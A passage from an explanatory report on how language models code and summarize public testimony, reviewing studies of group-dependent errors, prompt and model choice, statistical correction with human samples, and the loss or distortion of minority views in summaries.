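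The comparison also favors the classifiers somewhat, because the same sociologists supplied both their training labels and the answer key. If those sociologists consistently misread refugees in some way, the classifiers would copy the mistake and be marked correct. Their F1 of 0.54 is also low, so they still made many mistakes, but these depended much less on who was speaking.

### Whether newer models do the same

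GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are very old by the standards of late 2026. In the journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) added Llama 3, a 2024 model, and still concluded that language models can introduce bias. No one appears to have repeated the test on these interviews with a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models are much better at translation and following definitions, so the bias could well be smaller now, though this is a guess.

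The UK evaluations tested newer models and found almost no difference between demographic groups. However, they used written answers to British surveys and consultations, which are much easier to code than translated speech from a refugee camp.

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma* (2026) tested open-source models on developing codes from interviews with 21 Black men who had survived community firearm violence. Some setups found important codes, but the codes' relevance was low overall, and the models' guardrails caused what the researchers call "substantial narrative erasure". The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure whether error rates differ between groups. But a safety filter that reacts to violence would produce such a difference, because it would remove the most from the accounts of people who have the most violence to describe.

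### Identical comments from different people

In Cox's Bazar, refugees and hosts used different words, so a model could do worse on one group even if it wasn't told who was speaking. A model might also summarize the same words differently when given the speaker's name and occupation.

US federal agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and several now use AI tools to process the comments. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 182 of these comments, which were about environmental reviews and greenhouse gas standards. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Llama 3 to Claude 4 Opus and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

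The researchers first removed anything in the comments that identified the writer. They added an opening line with a name and an occupation, and a signature at the end. They used sixteen names that suggested different races and genders and paired each name with two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor, which made 32 versions of every comment. The models got a one-line instruction to summarize. Software then measured each summary's tone, length and reading level, and how close its meaning was to the original.

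Race slightly changed the tone and length of the summaries, but gender made no difference. The effect of race depended on the particular names and disappeared when the researchers reworded the instruction. Three of the four Asian names changed the summaries more than average, but the fourth, Hung Nguyen, did not. A study that used only one name per group could have reported racial bias or no bias, depending on the name.

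Occupation was the only label with a consistent effect. In all eight models, summaries of the street vendor's comments were less similar to the original than summaries of the financial analyst's identical comments. The gap was small, averaging about 1% and ranging from roughly 0.9% for Google's models to 1.3% for Anthropic's. The street vendor's summaries were also slightly more positive in tone and simpler by 0.7 of a school grade.

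Some of this may come from the occupation label itself. The reading-level formula counts syllables per word, and "financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor". If a 50-word summary mentions the occupation once, that difference alone lowers the street vendor's grade by 0.7, which is the whole reported effect. In a 100-word summary, it accounts for half the effect. Mentioning a street vendor instead of a financial analyst might also make a summary look less similar to a text about environmental regulation. The similarity score measures whether two texts cover the same topics, not whether the summary is faithful, and no human checked the summaries for faithfulness.

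An average of 1% can include a few serious errors among thousands of harmless rewordings. One model summarized a comment in detail when it had no label, but when the same comment was labeled as coming from a street vendor, the model wrote that the commenter had provided no further substantive feedback. A low average does not reduce the harm to a person whose argument is left out.

Writing quality mattered more clearly. Comments with better arguments, structure and vocabulary got summaries closer to the original. When the researchers added spelling and grammar mistakes to the weaker comments, the summaries barely changed. But they added only about two mistakes per 100 words, roughly half the rate that earlier research found among native English speakers, so the result may not extend to people who struggle to write in English. In an exploratory analysis, the gap between the two occupations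 was wider for comments with weaker writing.

An earlier conference abstract, *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, made much stronger claims about the same kind of system. Its initial testing suggested that summaries changed with the writer's gender and political affiliation, and it scored the representation of citizens' voices at less than half of parity on its own index. For example, it reported that phrases like "She urges" appeared only for women, which seems harmless by itself. Kim and colleagues' results are far more modest, but they are more useful evidence because the researchers preregistered their tests and reported them in full.

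A developer can avoid most of this problem by removing names and occupations before giving the testimony to the model, but this can take more work than expected. Kim and colleagues planned to check a sample of their automatic redactions, but the redactions needed so much correction that they reviewed every comment by hand. Redaction can also remove part of the argument. Ines's distance from the nearest hospital helps identify her, but it is also why her exception for people with no doctor matters. Removing names and occupations also doesn't help if the model interprets some people's words less accurately than others'.

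### How the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

A developer testing whether two groups differ must also choose a model and write a prompt, and another sensible developer would choose differently. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science datasets, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task. The datasets included tweets, news articles, party manifestos and open-ended answers from the British Election Study.

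They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "texts in group A get this label more often than texts in group B". The groups were, for example, texts by male and female authors, or texts with and without a keyword. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and the model's labels, and counted an error whenever the model's labels led to a different conclusion.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest ones about half the time. The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and hypotheses where they did not. With GPT-4o, the best performer, the error rates were:

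| What the human labels showed | What GPT-4o's labels led to | How often |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | A significant difference | 26% |
| A significant difference | No significant difference | 32% |
| A significant difference | A significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

Even when GPT-4o's labels gave the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

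On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Baumann and colleagues generated artificial labels with the same F1 scores as the models' labels but with random mistakes. For several models and tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the artificial ones did. Differential error would produce this result, because mistakes that are correlated with the groups being compared distort the comparison more than the same number of random mistakes.

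The 31% figure may overstate the problem for ordinary users. It counts a human result just below the significance threshold and a model result just above it as opposite conclusions, even though the two may hardly differ, and errors were most common near the threshold. The human results are also estimates based on samples. On the other hand, the researchers discarded every text on which the human coders disagreed, so the models had easier material. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o, all well behind those of late 2026. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns.

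Someone who wanted a particular answer could often get it by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this fell to about 70%. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the wrong direction.

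A follow-up, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), tested a defense in which researchers commit in advance to running their analysis on the next eligible model to be released, so they can't tune the prompt until it gives the answer they want. In the preregistered experiment, seven configurations produced false results on the existing model, and six of them did not on the next one. This suggests that most findings manufactured this way depend on the quirks of a particular model, but the defense doesn't help with mistakes that successive models share.

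### Uncertainty that the usual margin of error leaves out

Survey reports usually come with a margin of error, which reflects chance in who was sampled and shrinks as more people answer. It doesn't include how much the result would have changed if the analysts had used a different model or worded the prompt differently.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates these sources of variation. Leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of an average over N texts, V prompts and M models is

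variance = σ²(texts) / N + σ²(prompts) / V + σ²(models) / M

Collecting more texts shrinks only the first term. With one prompt and one model, the other two stay as large as ever.

Suppose 30% of the 80,508 people in Anthropic's interviews seem to hold some view. The usual standard error is 0.16 percentage points. If changing the coding model typically moved the result by 3 points, the real standard error would be about 3 points, or nearly 20 times as large. Averaging three models would bring it down to about 1.7. (The 3 points are invented, since nobody has published the figure for those interviews.)

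In Messing's applications, which included safety ratings and judgments of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. For the safety ratings, disagreement among the judging models accounted for most of the variance, and prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing also ran a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI responses is better. With 2,000 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval from one model and one prompt contained the average over all the models and prompts only 78% of the time. Larger samples lowered that rate because the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

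A small, inexpensive pilot with several models and prompts can help show where the variation comes from. Most of these tests concerned ratings of AI responses, so the exact percentages may not apply to testimony. Neither averaging nor voting among models removes shared errors, and all eight models in the federal comment test erred in the same direction on occupation.

### Using a human-coded sample to correct the count

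The standard remedy is to have people code a random sample of the responses and use it to measure the model's error. Statisticians have developed several versions of this, including prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. They differ in their details, but for a simple percentage the idea comes down to

corrected share = machine's share of all responses + (human share in sample − machine's share in sample)

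Suppose a consultation gets 10,000 responses from people like Ines's neighbors, and the model finds the worry about over-reliance in 21.5% of them. People then code a random sample of 500 and find the worry in 29%, while the model finds it in 20% of the same sample. The model's estimate is about 9 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 21.5 + (29 − 20) = 30.5%, close to the true figure of 30% in the earlier example.

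The correction can work even if the model is inaccurate and nobody knows why it makes mistakes, but it requires a random sample, or at least one where the researchers know each response's chance of selection. Checking only the responses that look doubtful, without adjusting for how they were chosen, would give the wrong correction.

The correction also requires human coders who haven't seen the machine's labels, because reviewers who started from those labels would shrink the correction. The human labels may also be wrong, as *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON* (2024) stresses. If the human coders also miss a worry told as a story about someone's sister, the corrected figure will still be too low.

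### What the correction costs in precision

The uncorrected estimate of 21.5% has a narrow 95% interval, from 20.7% to 22.3%, that doesn't include the true value. The corrected estimate is much less precise because the correction depends on only 500 people. If the model and the human coders disagreed on 16% of the sample, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and the interval would run from roughly 27% to 34%.

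An analyst could also ignore the model and use the human sample alone, which would give 29% with a standard error of 2.0 points. So in this example, running the model on 10,000 responses improves precision about as much as hand-coding another 150. The method helps most when the model is already accurate. If the model and the human coders disagreed on only 4% of responses, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, and matching that by hand-coding alone would take around 2,000 responses.

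Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. Adding some human labels to the model's without correction still produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time, compared with 5% for a valid test. One correction method, confidence-driven inference, brought this down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But correction also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

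The model may not add much if a team only needs to estimate how many people hold a common view and can hand-code 1,000 responses. It is more useful when human coding is scarce, or when someone needs to search all the responses for something a sample would probably miss.

### Correcting comparisons between groups

A single overall correction does not remove differential error. Suppose equal numbers of city and country residents respond, and the model's overall figure is 26% when the human-coded sample shows it should be 30%. Adding 4 points to both groups gives 34.5% for the city and 25.5% for the country, so the false gap is still nine points. Removing it requires a separate correction for each group, based on a human-coded sample from that group.

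A random sample may include too few people from a small group to give a precise figure for that group. If it includes 50 rural respondents, and the model and human coders disagree about as often as before, the margin of error on the rural figure is about plus or minus 11 points, which is too wide to tell whether a nine-point gap is real.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, had GPT-5.2 and seven other models rate how polite or offensive statements were, and compared the results with ratings from people of different ages. Their method starts with a random sample of human ratings, uses it to estimate which groups' ratings the model matches least well, and then collects more ratings from those groups. It weights each rating to compensate for its higher or lower chance of selection. The groups are made up of people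 who rated the text, not people who wrote it, but the statistics work the same way.

Newer models still need correcting on this kind of task. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness, confidence intervals based on its ratings alone contained the average human rating for an age group only about 12% of the time. With the standard correction, the intervals contained it 95% of the time.

Directing the human effort helped the hardest group, people over 50, a little. On the politeness task, the number of human ratings from this group rose from about 9 to 12, and its average error fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. The average error across all age groups rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.1 points, because more ratings from one group meant fewer from the others. On the offensiveness task, the error for the over-50s fell by less than half a point, while the average across age groups rose by about 2 points.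 A developer who cares about a small group would probably do better to decide in advance how many people from that group to code by hand.

### The individual answers stay as they were

The correction changes the total but not the individual labels. If the model missed Ines's worry about her sister, her record still omits it, even though the corrected total accounts for people like her.

These errors matter when someone uses the labeled responses for anything other than counting. Suppose 300 of 1,000 city people and 300 of 1,000 rural people share a worry, and the model correctly labels 270 of the city answers that express it but only 180 of the rural ones. Correcting each group separately puts both at about 30%. But if a drafter then looks through the correctly labeled answers for wording and examples, 60% of them will come from the city, and the missing rural answers will mostly be those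 that put the worry in an unfamiliar way. The drafter would know how many people were worried, but would have read too few of the stories about relatives to see what worried them.

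## Whether minority and unusual views survive summarization

A model can code every answer correctly and still leave some views out when it condenses thousands of answers into a page or two. Researchers who study this usually ask what happens to minority views, but they use that term in at least three senses, and a summary can represent minority views well in one sense and badly in another.

### Three meanings of "minority view"

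A short summary that gives each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it has to leave out views that very few people hold. Suppose 20 of 1,000 respondents want AI systems to refuse all medical questions. Their share of a 300-word summary would be six words, which is enough for "a few wanted no medical answers" but not for their reasons. A view that three people hold would get less than one word.

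Leaving those three people out is reasonable if the reader wants a rough picture of public opinion, but riskier if the reader is drafting a rule, because the rule will apply to them too. Guaranteeing their view a mention, with the number of people who hold it, adds only a sentence. But a summary that mentioned every view held by one person in a thousand would be nearly as long as the responses, so someone has to decide which views to include. A sensible test is whether the view would change the rule or the rule would mainly affect the people who hold it. Ines's exception for people with no doctor may come from only a handful of respondents, but a ban on doses would hurt those people most, so a drafter needs their reasons as well as their number.

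Some researchers instead ask respondents whether they think they are outnumbered. Ines might assume that hardly anyone else worries about doses, when in the earlier example 310 of 1,000 people mentioned them. Her belief doesn't justify giving the view more space, since the count already shows how common it is. But people who feel alone in a view may express it timidly or with many qualifications, and a model then has to read their answers more carefully to detect the view as often as it does in other people's answers. The mistaken belief may also be worth reporting.

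People who hold the majority position can also have unusual reasons for it. Someone might agree with most respondents that AI should never state a dose, and their reason might be that a pharmacy once misprinted the label on their own medicine. A summary that only counts positions would include this person in the majority and omit the reason. An unusual reason deserves a mention if it would change a rule, even if only one person thought of it, but not merely because it is unusual.

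### DeliberationBank

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well summaries represent people who think they are outnumbered and opinions with unusual content. For their dataset, DeliberationBank, they asked ten questions, such as whether social media sites should require real names and how to change tipping. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion in their own words. Five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

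Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, then wrote their own opinion on the question and rated how well the summary represented it, on a five-point scale from "not represented" to "fully represented". They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and they compared it with a second summary.

The opinions given to the models to summarize did not include the raters' own, so a low rating could mean either that the model had left a view out or that nobody in the sample had expressed it.

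Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human responses so that they could score many more summaries than people could read. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one summary, and predicts the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then had 18 models summarize the 3,000 opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion that went into it. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall average, 0.622, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the lowest, 0.550. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off.

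The models received instructions to write "an overall summary", with no mention of rare views. The results therefore reflect the models' default behavior, and they might have been different if the prompt had included a request for dissenting views.

For the tests on minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and the other asked how AI had changed the respondent's life. Respondents also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and those who answered "yes" formed the self-declared minority.

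To find unusual content, the researchers used software to turn each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They sorted the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic. Within each group they calculated a local outlier factor for every opinion:

outlier factor = average density around its 20 nearest neighbors / density around the opinion itself

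A value well above 1 means that an opinion has fewer others close to it than its neighbors do. The 10% of each group with the highest values counted as unusual.

In both tests, the judge gave the minority lower scores for representativeness than everyone else. Random groups of the same size as the unusual group showed almost no difference:

| Group compared with everyone else | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
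|---|---|---|
| People who thought they were outnumbered | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The researchers rescaled the ratings so that one point on the five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale. The largest gap, 0.08, is about two-thirds of the distance between "partially represented" and "mostly represented". A gap of 0.04 is about a third of a point. This is an average, so it could mean that every unusual opinion lost that much, or that 8% of them went from fully represented to not represented at all.

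The researchers repeated the test for unusual content on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups.

The people who thought they were outnumbered and the people who said something unusual were mostly different people. On tariffs, 9% of those in at least one group were in both, and on AI just under 10% were. Of all the tariff respondents, 1.8% were in both groups, compared with about 1.2% expected if the groups were unrelated. Thinking oneself outnumbered was therefore only a weak sign of having said anything unusual.

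In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a person who felt outnumbered wrote that it would take more data to know whether tariffs help or harm, though many others thought the same. Among the unusual opinions, one person welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race, and another used AI for help with fermenting kombucha. A summary of how AI has changed 1,000 lives would be just as faithful without the kombucha example. Part of the gap for unusual content may therefore come from omissions that a good editor would also make.

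Neither test covers the most obvious kind of minority view, one that few people hold. The search for unusual content treated each stance separately, so it would not flag someone who took a rare position for ordinary reasons.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these gaps come from the trained judge rather than from people. Its scores had an overall correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, and 0.47 for representativeness. General-purpose models did worse. Without examples to learn from, none of them exceeded 0.4 on any of the ratings, though GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness after seeing five rated examples. (On that measure of correlation, the judge scored 0.50.)

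Only one person rated each item, so nobody knows how closely two people would have agreed, and 0.48 may be better than it looks. The larger worry is that the judge's correlation with human ratings of representativeness fell to 0.20 when the researchers tried it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working.

The random groups rule out group size alone as the cause of the gaps. But the judge could still be giving low scores to unusual wording, whatever the summary contains. The random groups wouldn't reveal this fault, because they consist mostly of ordinary opinions in ordinary words. It would affect the unusual group, which the researchers selected because its members' opinions resemble few others. The judge's training included few examples like these, and the drop on new questions suggests that it performs poorly on unfamiliar material.

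The gaps are also slightly suspicious because they are so similar across models. On the ten questions, every model, from a tiny open one to GPT-5, had a gap between 0.031 and 0.040. If poor summarizing caused the gap, better summarizers should have had smaller ones. A fault in the judge would produce about the same gap for every model, but so would a tendency that all the models share.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding a clear sentence about an unusual opinion to a summary and checking whether the judge then scores that opinion as highly as a common one. Or they could ask the people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries.

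The result for people who felt outnumbered is less vulnerable to this problem, because many of them expressed fairly ordinary opinions. But Zhu and colleagues noticed that these people often sounded unsure, and the judge may give vague answers lower scores. The models probably do underrepresent both groups somewhat, since an overall summary tends to concentrate on what many people said, but the size of the gaps is much less certain.

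*DeliberationBank* is unusual in trying to measure representation. *When Models Disagree* (2026) examined 1,260 comments on a US rule about the items food shops must stock. It warns that a model's reading of public comments can look valid on standard accuracy scores even if nobody has checked whether it represents what people submitted.

Accounts of personal experience may be the content most at risk. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments on proposed US regulations written by models with comments written by people. Sixty percent of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of the people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims came from personal experience. The study tested writing rather than summarizing, but the researchers expect the same tendency in summaries. They argue that an agency would then learn only what a typical lawyer would have told it. If they are right, a summarizer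 would probably drop Ines's story about her sister.

### Speakers whom models left out of parliamentary summaries

A model might also omit people because of where their words appear in a long document. The introduction to the DeliberationBank paper lists this order bias among its findings, but the paper's analysis shows none. Zhu and colleagues tracked scores by position for two models summarizing 500 and 1,000 comments, and the scores rose and fell with no consistent pattern.

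In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates, containing 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

The usual way to score a summary is to compare it as a whole with the entire source, which hardly penalizes attributing a position to the wrong person. In a toy example, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72 for similarity in meaning, while a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.62. So Cunningham and colleagues had another model, Qwen3, extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, then compared this with the speaker's actual speech. Three people checked the extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

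The summaries represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst, and Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of them entirely. The Claude models represented early speakers best, and GPT-5 was the least affected by order. The study's regression implies an expected score for Claude Sonnet 4 of about 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.18 for someone halfway through. For GPT-5, the figures are 0.50 and 0.42.

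Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not reduce the bias in any of them. With GPT-5, it lowered the scores of speakers throughout the debate.

Breaking the task into steps worked better. The model first summarized each speech separately, using a template with headings such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then condensed the entries under each heading across all the speeches and wrote the final summary from those. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4's expected score for a speaker halfway through rose from 0.18 to 0.26, while the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38. A simpler version, which skipped the step of condensing by heading, did not significantly help the Claude models, and it made the dip in the middle deeper for Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

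The two studies' findings on order may differ because they measured different things. In DeliberationBank, an opinion counts as represented if the summary covers its content, no matter who said it. In the parliamentary study, the summary must also attribute the content to the right speaker. If speakers 3 and 20 make the same point and the summary credits only speaker 3, speaker 20's opinion counts as represented under the first measure but not the second. Debates are also harder to summarize than short survey answers.

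When a summary is used as an alignment target, including a view matters more than crediting the people who hold it, since a principle doesn't name them. A model that neglects the middle of its input therefore harms rare views much more than common ones. Suppose it ignores the middle third of 900 responses in random order. A view held by 300 people will still appear about 200 times in the rest, but a view held by only one person has a one-in-three chance of being lost. Summarizing the responses several times, in a new random order each time, would help, as would summarizing each response separately first.

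The study also found that, with the Claude models, speeches in languages other than English scored lower, and summarizing in steps mostly made no difference. Shuffling would not have fixed the lower scores, which appeared even when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some meaning, or the software that compared summaries with speeches may have been less accurate for some languages.

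The Claude models also included more of what left-of-center speakers had said, mostly by leaving out more of the other speeches rather than misrepresenting them. The largest group in that parliament was center-right, so a bias toward the largest group can't explain this lean. Phi-4 showed the same lean, but only after the step-by-step method reduced the number of speakers it left out.

### How the Habermas Machine treated dissenters

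Dissenters fared better in a Google DeepMind experiment. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people who disagree. The researchers tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five.

Each member first writes a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses the predicted rankings to select a shortlist, which the members then rank themselves. They write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses these to revise it. Both models were trained versions of Chinchilla, a much older model than any in the parliamentary study.

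To find out how much influence dissenters had, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the weight w in

statement = (1 − w) × majority position + w × minority position

Here the minority is the side with fewer members within a group, on average 29% of the total. The first statements gave the minority's views a weight of 0.29, exactly in proportion. After the dissenters objected, the revised statements gave their views a weight of 0.36, somewhat more than their proportional share.

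This is good evidence that a system can avoid simply siding with the majority, but the weight shows only which way a statement leans. A vague statement near the middle of the line would appear to give dissenters plenty of weight even if it contained none of their reasons. Outside raters compared the system's statements with ones that human mediators had written, and they saw no significant difference in whether the two included the minority's view. (The human mediators were trained for the task but were not professionals.)

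Support also shifted toward the majority during the discussions. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This shift isn't necessarily a fault, since people may have been persuaded, but the extra weight the statements gave dissenters did not prevent it.

The experiment also tested a much easier case than a large consultation. In a group of five, even a lone dissenter makes up 20%, and the model can account for every opinion in detail. Tessler and colleagues think the method could extend to hundreds of people, but they tested groups of no more than five. In a group of 1,000, a system designed to win endorsement might produce a statement bland enough for nearly everyone to accept, and five people who share a view would have little effect on the vote.

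The minority also gained its extra weight only after people had read and criticized the first statement. Most projects that collect testimony have no such step, so Ines couldn't point out that a summary had left out her exception.

Later critics have mostly questioned the goal rather than the measurements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its aim. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize, what to train on and how to combine preferences already involves a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism, saying that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without agreeing with all of it.

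The criticism matters for alignment targets because a developer might want both a statement that most dissenters can accept and a record of what they objected to. The statement is a reasonable starting point for a rule that will apply to everyone, but it is a poor record of the objections, which whoever revises the rule later will probably want to see.

### Labels, thresholds and length limits

Some rare views disappear because of rules that people set before the model reads anything, so a better model applying the same rules would lose them too.

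Anthropic gave each interviewee a single label for their hopes for AI. The smallest of the nine categories, creative expression, held 5.6% of interviewees, or about 4,500 people. The nine categories and the 1% who described no hope account for practically everyone, so anyone whose hope fitted none of the categories must have been placed in the closest one. Some rare hopes became visible only because Anthropic divided a category further. For example, about 5% of the people in "personal transformation" wanted a romantic connection with AI, which is roughly 550 people, or 0.7% of all interviewees.

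The classifier for concerns, which could assign several labels, picked up much smaller groups, down to the 2% who worried about geopolitics. With a single label per person, it would have discarded more than half of the concerns people raised. Using single labels can also hide views that aren't rare. If 10% of people hold a view but only a tenth of them consider it their main concern, single labels will show it at 1%.

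Minimum group sizes are another such rule, and they help protect privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without anyone reading their conversations. Claude summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude then writes a title and description for each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because their descriptions might identify a small business or the inhabitants of a village.

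Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has begun sharing its results with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company merges some undersized clusters with others and drops the rest. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially, after privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular piece of software. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics.

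These conversations are records of use rather than testimony, but a company could easily run interviews through the same kind of system. The threshold would then be more likely to remove people with rarer views.

A view can fall below the threshold even when enough people hold it. Anthropic warns that differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Suppose 60 people share Ines's worry about people who obey machines too readily, and the minimum cluster size is 25. Thirty of them talk mainly about something else, so their answers go into other clusters. The other 30 talk about the worry in two different ways and form clusters of 18 and 12. Both clusters are below the minimum, so the worry does not appear in the published results.

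Tamkin and colleagues found that the system sorted 94% of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations into the right broad category, but a threshold on cluster size doesn't affect categories that broad. To keep small clusters without exposing anyone, a developer could have a few trusted staff read them in confidence, or publish the number of people whose clusters were too small to describe.

Explicit limits remove views more openly, because readers at least know that something is missing. *Collective Constitutional AI* had a limit of 95 ideas, so an idea ranked 96th could not reach the model. The Consult rankings had a similar 5% cut-off, but it applied only to a check on the order of themes. When a model has to fit 1,000 answers into 300 words, it selects what to leave out and usually doesn't list it.

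A short text can cover a wide range of opinion if its writer aims for that. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated debates among the lawmakers of six Swiss parties on 12 questions that went to a national vote between 2024 and 2026. A model wrote statements of at most 200 tokens (around 150 words) meant to bridge the differences within each party. The researchers grouped the simulated lawmakers by opinion and counted how many groups each text covered. The short statements generally covered more groups than the party's own press release, which had no length limit.

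Press releases are an easy standard to beat, because a party usually writes them to present a united front. The lawmakers were also simulated by models, and their opinions may be easier to summarize than those of real politicians. Still, the result suggests that instructions about what to include can matter more than the summary's length. A developer who wants rare views to reach the drafter should probably ask for them explicitly, with the number of people who held each one, rather than just ask for a longer summary.

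## How summaries change what people meant

A summary can mention a view, report correctly how many people hold it, and still misstate it. Suppose a model includes Ines's exception for people who can't reach a doctor, but words it as "some respondents want AI to prescribe in rural areas". She would object to any rule based on that sentence.

### Five ways to misreport a view

None of these answers or summaries comes from a real survey.

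| Distortion | What the person said | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization: the summary covers more cases than the speaker did | "It misread my mother's blood test in March." | AI misreads blood tests. |
| Lost hedging: the speaker's doubt disappears | "I'd probably be fine with it reminding me about pills, but I've never tried it." | Supports AI medication reminders. |
| Ambivalence turned into a position: only one side of a mixed feeling remains | "It's company in the evenings, and I hate that it's company in the evenings." | Values AI companionship. |
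| Detached reason: a conclusion loses the reason it depends on | "It shouldn't write my son's essays, because then his teacher can't see where he's stuck." | Opposes AI help with essays. Wants teachers to be better informed. |
| Invented support: the summary adds evidence that the speaker never gave | "It should say when it isn't sure." | Wants AI to admit uncertainty after a confident answer misled them. |

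The parent in the essay example might well accept a tool that showed the teacher every draft, but someone who read only the summary would probably ban essay help.

Leaving out people's hedges does the most harm when a summary adds up their responses. If 200 of 1,000 people firmly oppose something and another 300 lean against it but aren't sure, a drafter who reads that "half of respondents oppose it" might write a hard rule when a default would have been enough.

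### Overgeneralization in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders marked whether each text's conclusions went beyond the sample studied by describing a whole category without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective"), putting a past result in the present tense, or recommending an action.

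The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high for a summary as for an abstract. For the full articles, the researchers also compared three models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) with experts who had summarized the same articles for doctors. The models' odds were 4.85 times the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would put the models at about 55%, less than three times the experts' rate.

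Models varied widely in how often their summaries drew broad conclusions. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained one. Given a simple request for a summary, Llama 3.3 produced 89 summaries with a broad conclusion, ChatGPT-4o 65, DeepSeek 46, ChatGPT-4.5 41 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40. Claude 2, a much older model, produced 19. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the originals. That seems generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, a model they count as overgeneralizing.

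Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's figure for broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds by 76% compared with a typical setting.

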